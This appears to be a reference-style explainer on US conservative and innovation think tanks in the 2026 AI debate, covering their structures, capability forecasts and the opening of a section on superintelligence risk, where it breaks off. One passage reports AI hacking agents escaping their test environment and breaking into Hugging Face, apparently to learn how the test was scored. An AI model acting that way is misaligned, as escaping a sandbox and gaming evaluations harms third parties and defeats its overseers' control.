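# Conservative and Innovation-Oriented Think Tanks in the US Debate on Advanced AI

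## Who the think tanks are and how they work

A think tank is a non-profit organisation that produces policy research and argument for officials, journalists and the public. Hood (2026), in *When think tanks lose their way*, traces the American form to the founding of the Brookings Institution in 1916. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, think tanks on the American right, and institutes devoted to technology and economic growth, have taken up artificial intelligence. Their staff argue over how capable AI will become, whether very advanced systems would be dangerous, whether the federal government or the states should write the rules, and what competition with China requires.

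These think tanks disagree with one another about AI. Republicans have held the White House since January 2025, and many of them have settled positions on abortion and taxes but not yet on AI, which gives the think tanks more room to influence them. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an August 2026 essay in The American Conservative, places most elected Republicans in a large, persuadable middle camp between religious and populist sceptics and Silicon Valley optimists.

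### Charities, lobbying arms and their neighbours

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. A think tank that wants to lobby more usually sets up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but whose donors get no deduction. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank in Washington, does research and education, while FAI Action, a separate legal entity, does the lobbying. The Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative institute, has a similar sister organization called Heritage Action.

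A charity can get into trouble for even appearing to campaign. In 1964 William Baroody Sr. of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and several of his senior staff advised the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, in their own time. According to doc.surf's *American Enterprise Institute*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, the tax authorities then investigated AEI for two years, and its officers afterwards tried to avoid looking partisan. In 1971 AEI released a report on federal money for supersonic airliners several days after Congress had voted, so as not to affect the vote. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Project 2025*, this angered Edwin Feulner and Paul Weyrich, who went on to found Heritage. Heritage, by contrast, is open about using research to influence policy. One of its employees told the article's writer in 2018 that the foundation does research "to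 build a case, to make the argument for policy change."

Newcomers can easily mistake trade associations and super PACs for think tanks. A trade association represents member companies, which pay its dues and steer its positions. AEI took its present name in 1962 to avoid being confused with one. A super PAC is a campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It buys advertisements rather than publishing research. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes several super PACs that spent money on AI in this year's elections, including the Leading the Future network, which is backed by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president.

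An AI safety charity is harder to tell apart from a think tank, because it is often a 501(c)(3) too and publishes much the same kind of paper. The two differ in why they took up AI. The founders of groups such as the Center for AI Safety set them up because they thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while scholars at Cato or Heritage already had views about markets, the family or national power before they turned to AI.

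### What they produce

Think tanks mainly produce policy papers, and Heritage published a fairly typical one in June 2026. *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards, 2026) covers the questions that Swanson and Richards expect AI to raise over the next decade, from jobs, chips and data centres to schooling and free speech. The first page lists a few key takeaways. A table sorts opinion about AI along several axes (how fast the technology is moving, whether it is good for people, what to do about safety) and gives a recommended policy for each. The paper aims to describe the landscape before anyone legislates, and it warns policymakers against acting first and asking questions later.

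Staff then use this material to testify before congressional committees, write opinion pieces for newspapers, and draft model bills, which legislators in any state can introduce with small changes. Think tanks also spread their ideas through events. The Foundation for American Innovation brings officials and technologists together in cities with large technology industries, and also builds software tools. The American Enterprise Institute has convened a standing council to discuss what AI means for human purpose. The institute's *AI Ethics Council* criticises most such bodies for skipping this question in favour of job loss and bias.

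Fellowships work more slowly, producing results years later, if at all. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, spends more than 30 percent of its budget on the university's professors and graduate students, according to its *Bridging the gap between academia and real-world problems*. Hood says one of the main roles of think tanks is to train people who go on to work on Capitol Hill, in presidential and governors' administrations, and in campaigns.

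The R Street Institute's *About R Street* lists a staff of more than 70 and about 600 media mentions and interviews a year. Heritage claims to reach tens of millions of people annually. These figures are self-reported and measure output, not whether the institutes changed any official's mind.

### Five families

The simplest way to sort the institutes is by what each one takes as given.

Free-market groups start from limited government and open markets. The Cato Institute, founded in 1977, is the purest case. Its *Mission, Vision, and Principles* ranks liberty as "the highest political value". R Street, which former Heartland Institute employees founded in 2012, wants government to be "limited" but also "effective", and the word "effective" gives its scholars a little more room to propose that the state do some particular thing well. Mercatus starts from economics, particularly how markets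 improve people's lives. AEI fits the group less neatly because its mission statement, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *American Enterprise Institute*, sets American strength and global leadership beside free enterprise.

The innovation groups care most about technology and growth. FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023. It believes that the people who build technology and the people who govern it know too little about each other. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and its Center for Data Innovation see the spread of new technology through business and government as the main source of rising productivity. Neither belongs to the political right. ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and its scholars have long favoured the kind of public support for industry that Cato's scholars oppose. The Abundance Institute, based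 in Utah, believes that bad policy and a fearful culture hold back emerging technologies.

Heritage and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) are conservative movement groups with close ties to the Republican coalition. AI is one of many issues they cover, from taxes to immigration. Heritage holds that conservative policies must fit together, so sound economics must also preserve strong families. AFPI, which veterans of the first Trump administration founded in 2021, is further from free-market orthodoxy than an outsider might expect. Its *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* rests on the claims that people need order as well as liberty to flourish, and that companies, given their incentives, are not natural stewards of that flourishing. The paper's proposed remedies include age verification and antitrust enforcement.

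The social-conservative and populist groups include the Institute for Family Studies, which starts from marriage and family life, and American Compass, which starts from workers and the view that markets should serve families and communities. In September 2025, Brad Littlejohn, then at American Compass, wrote *The right's looming war over AI* for WORLD. The article describes the rift between social conservatives and the "tech right" (the technology investors and executives who had rallied to Donald Trump) as a gaping chasm. Littlejohn is a party to the dispute, but The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* reaches a similar conclusion, that the alliance between technologists and traditionalists had collapsed within a year. The American Conservative is more cautious and treats the camps it describes as tendencies with fluid boundaries.

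The institutes, or parts of institutes, in the last family put defence and China first. The Hudson Institute starts from American power and alliances. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University belongs here only partly, since it houses economists as well as strategists, though the two can sound alike. For example, leaders of its Prosperity Program, an economics project, write in a Hoover piece that AI is a global race and that how Washington regulates it will determine whether the United States leads.

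"Conservative" is a poor label for the group as a whole. Heritage uses it proudly, but Cato does not accept it. Citizendium's *Cato Institute* explains that the word suggests an unwillingness to change, and that Cato opposes those social conservatives who want the state to intervene in private life. The Cato Institute's *About Cato* instead uses "libertarian" and "assiduously nonpartisan". In February 2023 an article alleged that AEI had held a staff meeting on whether it was still a conservative institution. Keller (2023), AEI's spokesperson, called the story "laughably false" and said that AEI is non-partisan, which leaves open whether it is conservative. R Street professes "classical liberal principles", Mercatus "market-oriented ideas" and FAI "an optimistic vision of the future", and none of the three uses the word "conservative" to describe itself.

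Outsiders' labels are not much more reliable. Gage classifies the Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on Republican Senate candidates, as a pro-AI ally of the tech right. The American Conservative calls the same group socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, again Littlejohn, who likens unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. That comparison is hard to square with Gage's label. A group can back candidates for reasons its advisers do not share, but anyone who relies on a single classification of these factions will put someone in the wrong one.

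### Institutions and authors

Several of these institutes leave policy positions to individual staff, so it is imprecise to write, as journalists often do, that the institute "supports" or "opposes" something. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) generally takes no institutional positions. Its "open-voice" policy lets staff hold their own views, endorse positions, talk to the press and openly disagree with colleagues, as long as what they do is consistent with FAI's work, values and mission. Keller gives a similar account of AEI, whose scholars are free to disagree with management and with each other. Brookings, outside the conservative world, has the same rule. When The American Conservative reports that AEI opposes the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, the safe reading is that AEI scholars who write about chips oppose it. This freedom has limits, because managers choose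 whom to hire and a shared mission narrows the range of views from the start.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why We Speak with One Voice* commits employees to "always publicly advocate for a single, unified position", which they first settle through private debate. Yet Heritage papers carry a disclaimer, such as the notice on the first page of the study by Swanson and Richards that nothing in the study necessarily reflects the foundation's views or is an attempt to help or hinder any bill before Congress.

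It is hard to take both the disclaimer and the one-voice policy at face value. The second half of the disclaimer closely tracks the limits on lobbying by charities, which suggests that it is there mainly for legal reasons. The one-voice policy is probably the better guide to how staff behave. The Dispatch interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and reported that the policy kept scholars in line with positions that Heritage's lobbying arm favoured. Still, a survey paper full of open questions is weak evidence of a settled Heritage position on AI.

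Staff also move between organizations, so an argument on AI is best attributed first to the person who made it and the date they made it. In December 2025 more than a dozen people left Heritage over a single weekend for a group founded by former Vice President Mike Pence. They included the entire legal, economic and data teams, as Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Foundation Suffers Defections as MAGA Tensions Grow* (2025) reported from that group's press release. Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, now works at OpenAI.

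### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI when a rival developer releases a better one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, so two experts who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though some bills in Congress use a lower threshold.

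Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The American Conservative describes it as federal legislation that prohibits states from making their own rules about AI. That version is the most disputed, but Congress can also preempt more narrowly, by overriding states on only some subjects or by replacing state rules with a national standard. A moratorium on state AI laws is a temporary form of preemption that bars states from enforcing their own AI rules for a set number of years, but does not pause AI development.

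### The debate in dates

Several entries from 2025 onwards draw on INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a September 2026 Japanese review of the American right's split over AI.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.
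- January 2025: Donald Trump returns to office, revokes Biden's order and signs one of his own to remove "barriers" to American leadership in AI.
- May 2025: The House of Representatives passes a budget bill that contains a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws; the Senate strikes the clause in July.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: Senator Josh Hawley attacks the AI companies at the National Conservatism Conference, hours before their leaders dine with Trump a few blocks away.
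- November 2025: David Sacks, the White House's AI chief, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist and Trump ally, clash over state AI laws in the vice president's office.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against some state AI laws, with exemptions for rules on child safety and data centres.
- First half of 2026: The Department of War treats the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, after the company refuses to drop two limits on military use of its models.
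- By June 2026: Sacks has left his post, and Pope Leo XIV has devoted his first encyclical to AI and the human person.
- July 2026: AI agents from OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.
- November 2026: Voters elect a new Congress in the first general election to test AI-focused super PACs, and Democrats gain more than 40 House seats.

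## How capable they think AI is and will become

In their June 2026 paper for the Heritage Foundation, Swanson and Richards place opinions about AI's capabilities on a scale from deflationist to inflationist. Deflationists think recent advances in language models and robotics differ little from what came before. They point to the limits of today's best models, and some expect progress to stop soon. Inflationists think current trends are revolutionary. Many of them expect exponential progress over the next two years to transform civilization, perhaps through superintelligence.

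Swanson and Richards recommend "prudent inflationism", which means taking the transformation seriously while avoiding hype. Their table also covers the value of technology, which divides transhumanists from neo-Luddites, and AI safety, which divides effective altruists who want aggressive intervention from accelerationists who think the benefits far outweigh the risks. They take a middle position on both questions. They lean quite far towards one end only on pace, where they expect AI to be more transformational than computers, the internet and mobile technology combined.

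Their evidence is mostly investment figures. American firms invested more than $2.2 trillion in broadband, mobile towers and early data centres between 1995 and 2025, and Swanson and Richards cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion for AI data centres and power over the next five years. These figures are weak evidence about capability because they show that investors expect AI to be valuable, and investors can be wrong, as many were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The paper is also less consistent than its table. At one point Swanson and Richards say that AI would provoke far less angst if it were called "stochastic statistical modeling", as a deflationist would.

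They do not say what evidence should move someone along the scale, but several kinds would be relevant. A deflationist should move if AI systems do well on problems unlike anything in their training data, finish long jobs without help, or raise output in the national statistics. An inflationist should move the other way if test scores level off despite more computing power, or if high scores still don't lead to more finished work.

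These tests measure different things, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right under set conditions. The economic test is whether firms and workers get more or better output by using the model, which also depends on cost, reliability, law and habit. Superintelligence means ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and no single benchmark covers that range. Someone can therefore think AI does very well on benchmarks but expect modest economic effects, as several think tank authors do.

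### Ball and Hammond at the Foundation for American Innovation

Dean Ball is close to the inflationist end on the pace of AI progress. He set out his forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation, where he was a senior fellow, posted it on its site on 5 February 2026. Ball expected the leading AI companies to automate much of their research within a year or two. He expected each company's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI agents. He thought 2026 would probably be the fastest year of AI progress so far, and called that a conservative forecast.

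Ball's argument has four premises. First, AI research consists largely of tasks such as designing experiments and improving how complex software runs. Second, most of this work reduces to software engineering. Third, models are reaching the level of highly competent humans at software engineering. Fourth, the AI companies' leaders and staff are sincere in calling automation a near-term goal and truthful in reporting that AI already writes much of their code. He asks readers to grant these premises and does not reargue them, because he thinks events have largely settled the matter.

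Ball is more cautious about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. He starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers at a single company make the use of computing power about four times more efficient each year. If discoveries rose in line with the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would produce a fortyfold gain. Ball thinks this unlikely, because people may already have found most of the worthwhile improvements. Automation might then only double the yearly gain, or add a fifth to it. Models are also poor at coming up with original hypotheses, and companies would still have to ration computing power among competing projects.

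Events since February have partly borne Ball out. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an outside test, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit Ball's view that models are better at running experiments than at judging which ideas are good.

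In a later essay, Hyperdimensional's *2023*, Ball predicts that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects this will happen within the next decade. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, so the more intelligent of two observers finds a better pattern or needs less data to find it. By this measure, people still beat language models, which need trillions of lines of code to become competent programmers. Ball takes little comfort from this gap because no known law of physics makes human efficiency the limit.

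Ball does think that intelligence can achieve less than many inflationists suppose. He argues that if a dry planet were about to gain an atmosphere and rain, no computation could work out exactly where its rivers would lie in fifty years any faster than the planet itself would produce them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Cells, ecosystems and economies are complex systems too, so a superintelligent machine would still have to run experiments, which take time and money. It would also lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the know-how spread among the employees of a Taiwanese chipmaker. Ball uses the argument mainly against predictions of human extinction, but it also gives a reason why science and industry might speed up much less than the machines do. It doesn't show how much less. Many useful problems have shortcuts, and Ball accepts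 that irreducibility does not affect every interaction with a complex system.

The timeline expected by Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, is harder to establish. His "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024) treated progress as accelerating, but the essay is too old to show what he expects now. His interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, focused on whether nineteenth-century government structures can adapt fast enough to AI. That question presupposes rapid change but doesn't specify a year. These sources suggest that Hammond is an inflationist by tendency, but they don't support assigning him a forecast.

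The Foundation for American Innovation also publishes more detached discussions of the boldest claims. Its essay *Kurzweilomics Revisited* examines the prediction, popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that AGI will raise income growth far above the historical trend. According to the essay, much of policy would depend on whether this is right. For example, if the economy grew by more than 100 percent a year from the late 2020s or early 2030s, as Elon Musk has speculated, there would be little reason to worry about the national debt.

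### Pethokoukis and the economists

In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, James Pethokoukis of AEI (2026) divides opinion into two camps. The "Acela Corridor Consensus", which he names after the train between Washington and Boston, consists mostly of economists at banks, government bodies and think tanks. They regard generative AI as an important general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, like electricity or computers, but see no strong evidence that its effects will soon depart from historical patterns. Members of the "San Francisco Consensus" expect superintelligence fairly soon. Pethokoukis puts himself in the first camp but says he constantly looks for evidence that it is too cautious.

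Pethokoukis is quite open to the possibility of fast technical progress. In July 2026, in *FP! Week In Review #41*, a digest of his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, he allowed that AGI and even superintelligence might come sooner rather than later. He objects to the economics of *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that readers may reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd when it has a plainly absurd premise.

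He reasons that if superintelligence implies growth that fast, and real-world limits make such growth impossible, then some step in the scenario must be wrong. One limit is political. Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs, and voters would be unlikely to accept the loss of most employment. The argument is strong against the growth figures but much weaker against the technical forecast. AI could improve quickly while the economy changes slowly, in which case the faulty step would be the assumption that superintelligence quickly leads to explosive growth.

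In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they call annual economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, which would still be a remarkable boom. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth below 2 percent for the next decade, and the economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

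Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which uses the same formula but reaches a very different conclusion because its assumptions differ. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025), a collection of such estimates, includes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh with more extreme assumptions. In that model, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year and cuts wages by about 85 percent.

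Pethokoukis therefore relies on productivity data and economic history. In AEI's *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (November 2026), he reported on a Federal Reserve paper that finds little or no effect of AI on productivity yet, though he still expects one. His earlier *Productivity paradox* (2025) argues that economists would expect a transformative technology to have a disappointing start, because firms need years to reorganize around it.

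The history supports him, but if weak figures fit both a slow revolution and no revolution, they are not evidence for either. Early figures are also not very reliable. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) notes that the first official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8 percent, later revised to 2.7 percent. Professional forecasters have tended to extrapolate the recent past and miss turning points. By 2004 they had raised their ten-year forecast to 2.5 percent, just as the computer boom was ending, and growth then averaged 1.3 percent. Productivity statistics would probably confirm an AI boom only years after it began.

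Other writers on the right emphasize speed more. Rinehart (2025), also of AEI, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in November 2025 that innovation had accelerated since ChatGPT appeared, and cited new models trained on DNA and robotics data. Stephen Moore of the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity goes further. *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach* (Compton, 2026) quotes him calling AI the "single greatest productivity revolution" in American history. Given the Federal Reserve's findings five months later, Moore's statement makes more sense as a prediction than as a description.

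### ITIF and the free-market scholars

Robert Atkinson, who founded ITIF, is nearer the middle. In ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* (2026), he uses the "hype cycle", a model in which a new technology passes through inflated expectations and then disillusionment before many firms adopt it productively. Atkinson sees poor corporate results from AI as a normal adjustment, not a sign of collapse. He expects large benefits, though less dramatic ones than the early hype suggested. The hype cycle fits the internet well, but some technologies never recover from the disillusionment, and the model gives no way to tell in advance which ones will recover or how long it will take.

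The economist Tyler Cowen, who chairs the Mercatus Center, separates capability from growth even more sharply than Pethokoukis. In April 2025 he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as AGI. Earlier that year he had guessed that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people and institutions would slow its spread. Few AI researchers would call o3 AGI, since it could not do many ordinary office jobs from start to finish. But Cowen's two claims are consistent, and they show that knowing when AGI will arrive may be of little help in predicting its effect on the economy.

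Scholars at Cato and R Street mostly approach AI as a regulatory issue. Their main argument is that new technology should be allowed by default and harms dealt with as they appear. This argument does not depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, nor does it imply that they think claims about AI's capabilities are exaggerated.

### What the deflationists have to explain

Deflationists who think models merely repeat patterns from their training data have to explain recent results on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released the benchmark in March 2026. It puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at the release, Claude Opus 5 about 30 percent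 in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day in September when it ran in a different harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in six months is very hard to reconcile with a claim that progress is about to stop.

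METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 results, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The January figures may be slightly inaccurate because METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

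METR also warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The May result is a lower bound, so Mythos Preview is at or beyond the limit of what the tasks can measure, but how far beyond is unknown. The result therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed this year. The longer-term rise, from minutes to many hours in three years, does not depend on the May result.

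Market prices have been a third kind of evidence for deflationists. The economist Robin Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias essay *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. A commenter on the essay added that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and the other private AI companies at perhaps $200 billion together, and took this to mean that markets expected AI to be a big deal, but nothing like an industrial revolution packed into ten years. Prices have since risen a great deal. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The commenter's point may still hold, since even that sum is small compared with the value of a second industrial revolution.

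### What the inflationists have to explain

Inflationists often treat a measure of AI capability as if it were capability itself. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, which is not a right-leaning institute, McGuire cites two studies that found capabilities doubling about every four months and concludes that AI will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. The arithmetic is right, since eight doublings make 256. But if METR's horizon is what doubles, the result is a model that can handle tasks 250 times longer, with a 50% success rate. From a 16-hour start, that means tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's full-time work. This would be extraordinary, but it would not mean that AI was 250 times more intelligent or produced 250 times as much.

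The link between capability and output looks weak even in programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Someone must still decide what to build, check it and find people who want it, and writing code more easily does little to speed up those steps.

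The kind of task may be part of the explanation. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds the most impressive results in software engineering ("SWE") tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. Much real work can't be checked this way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure the difference, including a real café and shop run by AI managers that deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Benchmark trends will be a good guide to the economy if the gap closes quickly, but otherwise they will keep overstating what firms can do with AI.

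Forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The earliest dates come mostly from AI companies and safety researchers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives odds in *Automating AI Research* on AI that builds its own successor. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI". The AI Futures Project forecasts the automation of coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts.

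| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor with no human involved | More than 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | AI fully automates AI research and development | A little under 30 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median of mid-2028 |
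| Ball, Hyperdimensional, 2026 | People build machines more intelligent than themselves | Within the next decade |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, on a demanding definition | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Deflationists should not rely too heavily on the 2050 date. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could transform much office work and still not meet it. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. Together, the two figures imply very roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

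In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave on average a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI will be able to run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots will be able to do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave a 61 percent chance to either that scenario or a more moderate one that would still be a significant advance on today. Even so, they did not expect major departures from the main economic trends. AEI's *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) similarly reported that about 80 percent of each group in a survey expected 2030 to look much like 2026. By contrast, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* reported in November 2026 that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

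### Whether the laboratories exaggerate

Many people suspect that AI companies overstate what their systems can do. The companies have reasons to, because they need customers and enormous amounts of capital, and a belief that AGI is near helps them attract both. Hanson adds that forecasters in general get more attention for more dramatic predictions.

The companies might also want to shape the rules, although critics disagree about which rules they want. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to act. Donovan, in *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, likewise urges readers to question the technologists' political motives. Critics on the right more often worry that frightening claims will lead to regulation only the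 largest companies can afford to comply with. Swanson and Richards repeat the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's allegation that the Biden administration nearly reduced AI to two or three government-approved providers. The same claim about AI's power cannot easily help a company both prevent regulation and bring it about, so a critic should at least say which one the company is pursuing.

Incentives explain a good deal about how companies present results. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but this is true only of its score using a harness with OpenAI's own features, not of its like-for-like score. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, but it used its own models to make the ratings. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the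 singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He pointed to the most extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled, in which American GDP rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year.

In the table of forecasts, Clark's odds of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 are about twice the Redwood writer's odds of nearly the same event. The gap could reflect self-interest, or it could exist because Clark sees unreleased systems that outsiders cannot. The forecasts alone do not show which explanation is right.

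The suspicion that AI progress is hype cannot explain the results that outsiders obtained themselves. Scores rose enormously on ARC Prize's like-for-like test, which OpenAI does not run. The horizons METR measured lengthened across models from competing companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that events are moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace the group predicted in *AI 2027*, which many readers took for science fiction. That figure deserves less weight than the other two results because the group is assessing its own forecast, but the group is also admitting that its forecast was too fast.

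This matters especially for Ball's forecast, which relies partly on laboratory staff telling the truth about their code. He now works at OpenAI, which is a reason to check his claims but not to think them false. The outside tests support him on how fast AI is improving, but they give much less support to the idea that AI can already do research on its own.

Anthropic forecasts "powerful AI" by early 2027. The Redwood article is sceptical of this forecast and sets out what would have to happen for it to come true. Those conditions and the early date will make the forecast easier to judge than most.

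## Whether superintelligence would be dangerous

Dean Ball expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade, but he argues against predictions of human extinction. In *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, an early issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he describes the argument he will assess for existential risk ("X-risk"), a threat to humanity's survival. The leading AI companies want to build machines that surpass people roughly as people surpassed chimpanzees. When people did so, they became the top predator wherever they went, and many other species died out. By this reasoning, people might fare as badly beside a superintelligence.

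The think tanks argue mostly about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Few of their writers deny that people could do great harm with AI, but they disagree about whether an AI system could do great harm that nobody intended.

### July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

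Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces his post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI aligned with human aims, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Amodei also thought AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

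Luke Nicastro reports in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (The American Conservative) that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported Amodei's idea, but President Trump did not. Trump wrote on Truth Social that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and called AI risk a "HOAX".

Trump's own administration had sounded different in June, when it issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum within a week of each other. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes both as a turn towards caution. Trump could reconcile the two positions by saying that hackers are a real danger and runaway machines are not, but he does not draw that distinction in the posts that Nicastro quotes.

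### Harper's argument from motive

Jim Harper of AEI gave the most direct denial in November. Harper (2026), in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, maintains that AI "loosed on the world" would have no reason or impulse to harm people. His argument has this form:

1. An agent does not harm people unless it has a reason or an impulse to do so.
2. An AI system, even one that nobody controlled, would have neither.
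3. Therefore AI will not kill us.

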